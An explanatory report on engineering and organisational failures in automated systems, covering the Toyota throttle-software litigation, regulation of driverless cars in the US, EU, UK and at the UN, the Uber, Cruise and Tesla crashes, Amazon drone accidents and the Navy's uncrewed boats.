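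The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. Over about ten months, NASA's engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code from a 2005 Camry, exposed cars to electromagnetic interference and took failed pedals apart. In 2011 they said they had found no electronic fault that explained the reports of large throttle openings. They did find that two particular faults in the pedal's sensors could together open the throttle without a warning, but they saw no sign in warranty records that this had happened on the road. They also cautioned that failing to find an electronic cause did not prove there was none. NHTSA blamed trapped pedals, sticking pedals and drivers who pressed the wrong pedal. In most of the crashes for which it had useful data from the car's recorder, the driver had braked late or not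 at all.

The case against the software became public in an Oklahoma court in October 2013. Six years earlier, Jean Bookout could not stop a 2005 Camry while leaving a highway. The crash seriously injured Bookout and killed the passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, an embedded software consultant, testified for the plaintiffs. Barr's team had studied the code for longer than NASA had, and had also seen a monitoring chip's program, which NASA had not seen.

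Barr told the jury that the software had more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of a program can change, and that it broke a widely used set of coding rules tens of thousands of times. NASA had believed that the main memory could correct corrupted bits, but Barr said it could not. By this account, a single corrupted bit could stop the task that set the throttle angle. That task also contained several of the fail-safes, and the program meant to detect a stopped task could fail to do so. When testers deliberately stopped the task in a Camry, the throttle could stay open. If the driver was already braking, a backup might not act until the driver released the brake. Koopman testified that Toyota's development process fell short of accepted practice.

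Toyota answered that nobody had shown this happening in Bookout's car or in any other real crash. The testers had introduced the fault on purpose, and a corrupted bit leaves no trace once the power is off. The jury awarded the plaintiffs $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

The trial therefore established that the software could plausibly lose control of the throttle, and the jury thought this the more likely explanation, but the trial did not establish that it had happened. In the Therac-25 case, investigators knew which keystrokes led to the overdose, but nobody has found an equivalent sequence for the Camry. Drivers also press the wrong pedal in cars of every make, including those with mechanical throttles, so pedal error is a strong rival explanation even when the code is bad.

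Poor code is better evidence about the process that produced it than about the cause of any one crash. The number of rule violations proves little, because most are harmless. The task that combined throttle control with its own fail-safes is much stronger evidence, because it shows a specific way the system could fail. It also weakens NASA's reassuring result, because no practical amount of testing can rule out a failure that needs one particular bit to flip at one particular moment. Ruling out that failure would have mattered much less if the system had an independent backup.

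Some of the harm was avoidable whether or not the code was faulty. Several other carmakers already used brake override, which closes the throttle when the driver presses both pedals. Toyota added it across its range only after the San Diego crash. Brake override would probably have limited the harm from trapped and sticking pedals, but it would have helped when a software task stopped running only if it ran independently of that task. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to resolve a criminal case and admitted that it had misled the public about the mats and pedals.

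### Who checks in the United States

Toyota did not need NHTSA's approval for the Camry's throttle before selling the car, and makers of driverless cars do not need its approval today. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal performance standards, and NHTSA investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but none of them tests whether an automated driving system can drive.

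On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, and NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla had certified that the cars meet all applicable standards, even though they have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Investigators want to know how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards do not apply.

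One federal safety standard requires the driver to work the main brakes with a foot control, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's Cybercab, a car with no brake pedal. On 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that failing to answer fully and truthfully can cost Tesla up to $139 million. Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules for human-operated vehicles were never meant for a car that does all the driving. Outsiders cannot check whether Tesla argued this, because it marked its whole answer confidential. The public version is one sentence long, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

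Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tried to certify its own vehicle in 2022. After a standoff of about two years, it gave up and asked for an exemption, which caps production at 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox received approval in July 2026, according to Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026). Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains that Tesla would rather avoid an exemption because its plans depend on producing Cybercabs by the millions. The law may also change before the dispute ends, since NHTSA has begun work on eight new rules, including ones on brake pedals and mirrors. NHTSA says the existing standards apply until the new rules are finished.

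Even if Tesla loses, the audit will not show whether the Cybercab drives safely, because a car with a brake pedal can still fail to detect a cyclist. NHTSA can address dangerous driving through its separate power to investigate defects in vehicles already on the road. On 9 October, it began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) mentions three links to video footage and lists no crashes or injuries. If the agency found a safety defect, Tesla would have to carry out a recall, which might involve only a software update. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars and can suspend them.

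This system lets a good design reach the road without waiting for a busy government office to approve it, and the 737 MAX showed that advance approval can fail. But school zones obviously belong on a robotaxi's list of hazards. If the allegation is true, Tesla should have found the problem before a member of the public did.

### Approval before sale

In the European Union, an authority has to approve a driverless system before the maker can sell it. Under the 2022 regulation, the maker must document that the system is free of unreasonable risk, meaning risk higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This documentation is in substance a safety case. The authority, or a technical service working for it, examines the documentation, tests the vehicle and audits the maker's safety management system, which is the company's procedure for finding hazards, controlling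 changes and learning from incidents.

Approval covers only vehicles on predefined areas or routes, and automated parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) describes a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type and prepares to lift it only for automated parking at up to 30 kilometres per hour. The new tests include checking that the car stops before it reaches an object behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The object represents the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The manufacturer specifies that road user's size, but the authority sets the criteria for passing.

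The United Nations rules have a broader reach. A UN forum in Geneva adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's earlier article on the draft, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, says that makers must submit a safety case and that their safety management systems are subject to audit. The system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that it relies more on this kind of assurance than on explicit performance figures. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations to fit vehicles without driver controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*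 (2026). NHTSA has not finished the corresponding work on American standards.

The vehicle-rules tracking site GlobalAutoRegs lists the same requirements in two legal forms, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries accept each other's approvals. The technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but does not require them to accept each other's approvals. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, but in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an official of the responsible working party gave January 2027. January is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because new regulations under the 1958 agreement normally wait at least six months.

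Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation as self-driving, and the safety principles must aim for at least the level of careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026. The Act leaves the detailed evidence requirements to regulations, so it does not itself make a safety case compulsory. The UN rules could fill some of that gap, and Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects them to help bring driverless vehicles to the UK.

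| Rules | Approval before sale | Safety case compulsory | Safety management audit compulsory | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | No | No | No | In force, standards under revision |
| EU | Yes | Yes, in substance | Yes | In force for limited uses |
| UK | Yes | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Full system planned for 2027 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adopted, expected in force January 2027 |
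| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Depends on the country | Yes, once a country adopts it | Yes, once a country adopts it | Adopted, awaiting national rules |

A compulsory audit depends on having enough skilled auditors. The FAA had too few to examine Boeing's work closely, and approval authorities will also need people who can find flaws in an argument about a neural network. The United States voted for the technical regulation, but as Sidley explains, countries have to put it into effect through their own rulemaking. Until NHTSA does so, a company can put a driverless car on American roads without showing a safety case to any federal official.

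## What engineering failures lay behind the Uber, Cruise and Tesla crashes?

In the United States, outsiders usually learn how a company engineered its self-driving software only after somebody gets hurt. Crash investigators have documented the engineering at three companies in detail. Uber was testing a prototype with an employee in the driver's seat, Cruise ran robotaxis with nobody in that seat, and Tesla sells driver assistance that its customers have to supervise.

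### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit but had no crosswalk, and the car was going about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's data, is the best account of the crash. No sensor or computer had reported a fault.

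| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between staying still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
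| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, far enough for the car to stop, but the software failed to predict her path correctly. It needed her earlier positions to do so, and it discarded them each time it changed her classification. It then treated her as a new object and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted the usual motion for that type of object, which for vehicles and bicycles meant following their lane. So for more than four seconds, it predicted that a person walking steadily across the road was either standing still or travelling along it.

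Uber's software was not programmed to anticipate pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and could predict such a crossing only from a continuous track. Labelling Herzberg a pedestrian would therefore have helped only if the label had lasted. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block. Uber had even used motorised dummies to train the operators for this hazard.

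The software did not detect an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second while the software checked the danger or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely. By then it was too late to do so, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

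Removing the one-second delay, probably the most notorious part of the design, would have changed little on its own. When the delay began, most of the useful time had already gone on wrong predictions, and the car had about 22 metres left at 43 mph. Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second of braking. A rough calculation from those figures gives an impact at about 35 mph if braking had started at once within that limit, and about 23 mph with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash.

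### The safeguards Uber removed

Volvo had built the SUV with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. This braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between the systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had a stake in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

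That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

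To a safety engineer, this kind of inattention is a hazard to design against, like sensor failure. Decades of research in aviation and industrial control show that people are bad at watching automation for rare mistakes, and get worse as the automation improves. Uber also had its own evidence, having caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom reviewed video from its driver-facing cameras and usually did so only after someone reported a problem.

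| Missing safeguard | Was it available before the crash? |
|---|---|
| Keeping an object's track when its label changes | Probably. Uber made the change within nine months |
| Software that expects people to cross mid-block | Yes. Uber already trained its operators to expect it |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Yes, it was on the car. Uber and Volvo resolved the conflicts by December 2018 |
| A second operator | Yes. Uber used two until autumn 2017 |
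| Regular checks on operators' attention | Yes. The cameras were already there |
| A safety manager and a formal safety plan | Yes. Safety management systems were established in aviation |

The first row has the weakest support, because its only evidence is a repair made after the crash, while the other rows do not depend on hindsight. Emergency braking, a second operator or regular review of the video would each have had a good chance of preventing the death or reducing the impact, so the crash was an avoidable engineering failure.

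Uber had a reason for each decision. False alarms are a real danger, the radars did interfere with each other, and a new tablet had simplified the second operator's note-taking. But Uber limited the car's braking on the assumption that a human would step in, while also making that human less reliable. Uber had no safety department or formal safety plan, so nobody was responsible for assessing the combined effect of these decisions. No outsider assessed it either, because Arizona didn't require companies to apply before testing.

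### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Five years later a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street. The two companies hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed the lawyers' report with a California regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines of both firms:

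- 7.9 seconds before impact, the woman steps onto a crosswalk against the signal. The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan beside it have just set off from a green light. The Cruise car more than doubles its speed while she crosses its lane, because its software predicts that she will be out of the way in time.
- At 4.7 seconds, oncoming traffic forces her to stop in the Nissan's lane.
- At 2.9 seconds, the Nissan hits her at about 22 mph. The Cruise car, one lane over, does not slow down.
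- At 0.8 seconds, she enters the Cruise car's lane about 21 feet ahead of it. Braking immediately would have avoided contact, but the software sends no braking command for another half second.
- The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, runs over her with a front wheel and stops 1.8 seconds after the impact.
- A twentieth of a second later it moves off again and drags her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.
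- At 8.8 seconds after the impact, it comes to rest. Her body was making a wheel slip, and the software had responded to the slipping. It had not recognised that anyone was under the car.

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

The car moved a second time because Cruise had programmed it to reach a minimal risk condition after some kinds of collision by pulling over, out of the way of traffic. The software misclassified this frontal impact as a side impact, which called for pulling over. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software also failed to identify that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

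Exponent found no failed hardware or software, so the Cruise crash was a performance shortfall. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) relays a finding that the car had accurately detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, but that describes the earlier part of the sequence. By Koopman's timeline, the software stopped tracking her two seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and recognised her only intermittently after that.

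### Which part of the Cruise crash was avoidable?

The first impact was hard to foresee. Cruise staff had some reason to call tracking a pedestrian through such an event an "insane hypothetical", because few engineers would list a person thrown from the next lane as a hazard. But the software's own predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, and it did not take this into account. Koopman also points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A car that obeyed that rule would have been moving more slowly when she landed in front of it, even if nobody had foreseen the collision with the Nissan. Ordinary caution might therefore have made the first impact less severe, though it is less certain that it would have prevented it.

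The dragging was avoidable. Any car that hits a pedestrian may end up with the person underneath, and Cruise had a published example. In Tempe the impact pushed Herzberg under the Volvo, which carried her 75 feet. UL 4600 had also been prompting makers since 2020 to consider what a car does after a crash. At least four safeguards were missing:

- a rule to stay put after any collision that might involve a person
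- a pause until a remote assistant has looked at the scene
- software that assumes a pedestrian who vanishes from tracking at close range is still nearby
- a way to check underneath the car before it moves

Fixing the first two failures required no advance in machine learning. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the Cruise car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time.

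Stopping in traffic can be dangerous too, and Cruise had been heavily criticized for cars that blocked streets. Koopman suspects this criticism encouraged designs that kept the cars moving. That would explain a general preference for pulling over, but it is a poor reason to drive on immediately after hitting what might be a person. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and, according to NHTSA, described the defect as pulling over when the car should have remained stationary. Cruise said the new software would have kept the car still on 2 October.

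### What Cruise disclosed

The organisational failure began after the car stopped. Cruise first classified the crash as minor. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise did. At 3:45 the next morning an engineer posted to a company-wide channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had been told this before Cruise met regulators later that day.

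In those meetings Cruise did not mention the dragging. Its staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and waited for questions. Bad internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA, and journalists saw only a clip that ended before it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

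Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. That conclusion deserves somewhat less weight because the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, noticed that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

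The technical failure caused the woman's injuries, and better disclosure could not have prevented them. But Cruise's silence put other people at risk, because its other cars stayed on the road with the same post-crash behaviour for another three weeks. Regulators could have acted sooner if they had known about the dragging.

### Tesla and the driver who stops watching

Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road throughout. The hazard is that the driver is looking away when the car approaches something the software cannot handle.

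NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) summarises an investigation of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. The agency excluded about half because there was too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot turned out to be irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467, the car hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had turned off Autosteer by moving the wheel, apparently by accident, and the car drifted off the road with cruise control still on.

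The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the length of time the hazard was visible for 109 of them. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for ten or more. Among the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of the drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

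Many of these drivers had done what the car required. Tesla's main check on attention worked as designed, but it measured the slight force of a hand on the steering wheel, which a driver can supply while looking at a phone. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 crashes from an earlier stage of the inquiry, when NHTSA was focusing on Teslas that hit stationary emergency vehicles. All 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel, and none took evasive action in the last seconds. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the final minute, and four gave none at all.

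NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla an outlier. When a driver made a small steering correction, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, which could discourage drivers from steering. The other systems the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

These findings do not show that Teslas on Autopilot crash more often than other cars. Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of the crashes that American police record. NHTSA based its case on a pattern of drivers failing to react to things in plain view, not on a crash rate.

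After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other makers find better ways to sense whether drivers are paying attention, and that they restrict each system to the conditions it was designed for. In 2017, GM began selling a system with both safeguards, using a camera to track the driver's eyes and a map to limit the system to certain motorways. Where the hazard was visible for five or ten seconds, a camera would probably have prompted many of the drivers to look up, but it would have helped less in the eight crashes where the hazard was visible for under two seconds. On this evidence, the frontal crashes as a group count as an avoidable engineering failure, though some of them might have happened anyway.

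### The recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. Tesla conceded in its notice to NHTSA that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". But according to a chronology published by AutoInformed, the company did not agree with the agency's analysis and filed the recall to resolve the matter.

The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings. According to the notice, as quoted by Teslarati, it would also include extra checks when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways or approached traffic controls, and suspension for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still use Autosteer on ordinary roads. Safety engineers prefer removing a hazard to warning people about it, but Tesla chose mostly warnings.

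Four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. Part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars by January 2026, or almost 99 percent. That figure doesn't show whether the software keeps drivers attentive, which is the point in dispute.

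### The Benavides verdict and Tesla's defence

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the responsibility on the driver and 33 percent on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

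Tesla argued that the driver alone caused the crash. The driver was speeding with a foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's cruise control and stops it from braking for obstacles. The driver had also accepted responsibility from the start. Tesla said no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the collision, and none would today. Tesla also says that it tells owners to keep their hands on the wheel and stay alert, that drivers agree to this before using Autosteer, and that its own figures show fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on. It said the verdict would set back car safety by discouraging companies from developing lifesaving technology.

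Tesla's strongest argument is that the driver was pressing the accelerator while looking down for a phone, which can cause a crash in any car. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot and let them use it on roads it was not designed for. If Tesla had limited Autosteer to motorways, as the NTSB recommended in 2017, this driver would have been steering by hand and might not have reached for the phone. That is plausible, but weaker than the evidence from the frontal crashes as a group, and the jury's percentages are a judgement about responsibility, not an engineering finding. In early 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, which Tesla had said it would appeal.

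### Katy, Texas, 2026

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, near Houston, and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that a driver-assistance system was on at the time. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) notes that the driver was not drunk and was cooperating, and that it was unclear whether the system had contributed to the crash. NHTSA announced a special crash investigation on 22 June.

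The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) reports Tesla's account. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's self-driving work, said that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, reached 73 mph and was still pressing it after the crash. This is compatible with the driver's statement, since a driver can override a system that is switched on. If investigators confirm the data, pressing the wrong pedal becomes a strong possibility, as it was in many of the Toyota crashes. But the cause should be treated as open, because the data came from Tesla and a record of the pedal's position does not show why the driver pressed it.

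NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which drivers must likewise supervise. In October 2025 it opened an inquiry into reported traffic violations. In March 2026 it escalated another inquiry, which covers 3.2 million cars and examines whether the system fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers about it.

### Untested assumptions about people

All three companies relied on assumptions about people that they could have tested. Uber assumed that one employee, alone at night, would keep watching a car that rarely made mistakes. Tesla treated a hand on the wheel as a sign that the driver was paying attention. Cruise assumed that its software would correctly locate the injured person after a collision. Boeing had made the same kind of mistake when it assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

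Testing for these failures would have been cheap compared with developing the cars. Uber could have reviewed a week of the video it was already recording. Tesla could have put ordinary owners on a test track and compared where they looked with the force they applied to the steering wheel. Cruise could have laid a dummy under a stationary car and checked whether the software would drive off. The companies could have run these tests without foreseeing the television show, the parked fire engine or the Nissan.

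The companies differed in how much they could influence the people involved. Uber hired, trained and filmed its operators, so it could have put a second person in the car or disciplined anyone who used a phone. Tesla does not train its millions of customers, who bought the system partly so that they could relax. Nearly all the protection therefore has to come from the car's design. Cruise had nobody on board to correct a mistake, and its remote assistants could help only if the car waited for them.

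## What has gone wrong with drones, uncrewed boats and workplace robots?

Outside road driving, the best-documented failures involve Amazon's delivery drones, because the NTSB investigates some drone accidents much as it does other aircraft accidents. The US Navy has published far less about its uncrewed boats. The evidence on factory and warehouse robots is mostly short injury reports from employers. Hardly any of this evidence shows a learned controller causing harm.

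### Two drones over Oregon

Amazon's MK30 is an 83-pound drone with six propellers that flies itself to customers' yards and drops packages. On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software at its range in Pendleton, Oregon, when an MK30 coming in to land cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet. Both fell, but nobody was injured. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of an NTSB record, gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude reading caused by a recent software update.

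A drone has to stop its propellers after landing, so its software must detect when it has landed. The MK30 estimated its height with lidar. After the update, false lidar readings indicated that the drone was on the ground, and the software stopped the propellers in flight. This hazard was not new. The Mars Polar Lander had shut off its engines in the same way in 1999.

Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had some protection against this. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, a repost of a Bloomberg investigation, describes two metal prongs under the drone's body, called squat switches, which the ground pushed in on landing. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the MK27 registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed, so a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the propellers. Amazon left the prongs off the MK30.

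Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the old sensors would have prevented the crashes. It also said it had found other ways to replace the sensors' function and that the FAA had validated the design. After the crashes, Amazon changed the software to use several sensor inputs, so one wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident.

Bloomberg reported that rain had confused the lidar, but according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Knowing whether it rained would help to explain what was wrong with the update, but it matters less for judging the design, as with the broken sensor on the Ethiopian 737 MAX. In January 2025 Amazon also paused deliveries over concerns that dust in Arizona was interfering with the drones' altitude sensors.

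### Why three sensors can fail like one

Backup sensors, like backup flight computers, are little help in a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes them all fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that a sensor falsely reports a landing on one flight in 1,000. With three independent sensors and a two-out-of-three vote, a false report requires at least two sensors to be wrong on the same flight, which happens about three times in a million flights.

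Now suppose that a tenth of the false reports come from something that affects all three sensors at once. Engineers call this share the beta factor, $\beta$. If $p$ is the chance that one sensor is wrong, the chance of a false landing is roughly

$$3\,[(1-\beta)\,p]^2 + \beta p \approx 0.0000024 + 0.0001$$

That is about one flight in 10,000, or 34 times as often as with independent sensors. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the shared cause, so adding more sensors of the same kind would barely help. If all three were lidars running the same faulty update, $\beta$ would be close to 1 and the vote would be almost useless.

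The metal prongs were valuable because they worked differently from the lidar, and neither dust nor a bad lidar update could push them in. But the two prongs were alike, so a jolt in flight might have pressed both and outvoted a correct lidar reading. A safer rule would also keep the propellers running whenever an air-pressure reading showed the drone was well above the ground.

Identical software also gives a fleet a common cause of failure. Two independent faults would be very unlikely to bring down two drones within four minutes of each other, but both drones had the same update.

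If Bloomberg's account of the sensors is right, the missing check was an avoidable engineering failure, because Amazon had already built a drone with that check. Amazon deserves credit for finding the regression over its own test range instead of over a customer's house. Crashes at a test site are weak evidence of sloppy engineering in general. For example, another MK30 was in a collision at Pendleton in February 2025, and NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) shows that staff had deliberately put a cart in the delivery area and flown a second drone overhead.

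That March, software on another company's aircraft also misidentified the stage of flight. According to RecallCheck's *PYKA INC PELICAN*, a software error switched an uncrewed Pyka Pelican into the mode for abandoning a takeoff. This reduced the throttle too early, and the aircraft landed hard.

### One crane, two collisions

Amazon's drones were making commercial deliveries in Tolleson, Arizona, when two of them hit the same crane on 1 October 2025. Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025) reproduces the NTSB's accounts of both collisions, which give these times:

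| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers raise a mobile crane, later estimated at 197 feet high |
| 9:49 | A drone with a planned height of about 200 feet hits the crane |
| 9:56 | Another drone leaves the delivery centre in the same direction |
| 9:58 | It hits the crane |
| About midday | Amazon's next scheduled scan |

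Amazon had clearly foreseen the hazard, because the scans were meant to find new obstructions. But the scans were about five hours apart, and workers can put up a crane in half an hour. Amazon could not count on a warning from the builders either, because federal rules generally require notice to the FAA only for structures taller than 200 feet, and this crane was probably just below that.

The MK30 is also designed to land when it encounters an obstacle, using cameras and other sensors to find a clear spot. The factual report, copied on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), does not explain why this feature failed to protect either drone. More frequent scans or a higher route would probably have prevented the first collision, though a higher route has drawbacks, such as flying closer to crewed aircraft.

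There is a stronger case that the 9:58 collision was avoidable. The first drone's data stopped more than seven minutes before the next one set off. Since the nineteenth century, railway signallers have kept trains out of a section of track until the previous train is known to have left it. The equivalent for drones is to hold departures when a drone unexpectedly stops sending data. Amazon could have done this without better perception software and without anyone knowing there was a crane.

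### Cables over back gardens

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a delivery. It made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, and Amazon reported the incident itself. On 20 November 2026, an MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away from a delivery to a house in Huntington Woods, Michigan. The customer said that the cable knocked off a propeller. The drone came down on a neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines (Gil, 2026, *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*). The crash injured no one.

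The FAA is investigating, so it is too early to settle on a cause. Gil reported on 25 November that the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate, while Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) lists both agencies as investigating. Thin cables are hard for sensors to detect, and a cable strike alone doesn't prove bad engineering. But after Waco, cables above the delivery point belonged on Amazon's list of hazards, and the company could have surveyed yards beforehand and refused the risky ones. After the Michigan crash, the customer said the house had gone on a no-drone list.

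Amazon says such incidents are extremely rare and that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. At that rate, a failure that occurs once in a million flights would happen about twice a year.

### The Navy's boats

In 2025 the US Navy tested small uncrewed boats, and three of the tests went wrong within three months. The boats' hulls and control software often came from different companies.

In May, 30 boats that relied on software from Anduril, a defence company, rejected their inputs and idled as the Navy tried to launch them. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that crews spent the night towing them in and that four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if the software configuration was not corrected. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Idling is a reasonable minimal risk condition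 for one boat in open water, but 30 drifting boats are a hazard to everyone around them.

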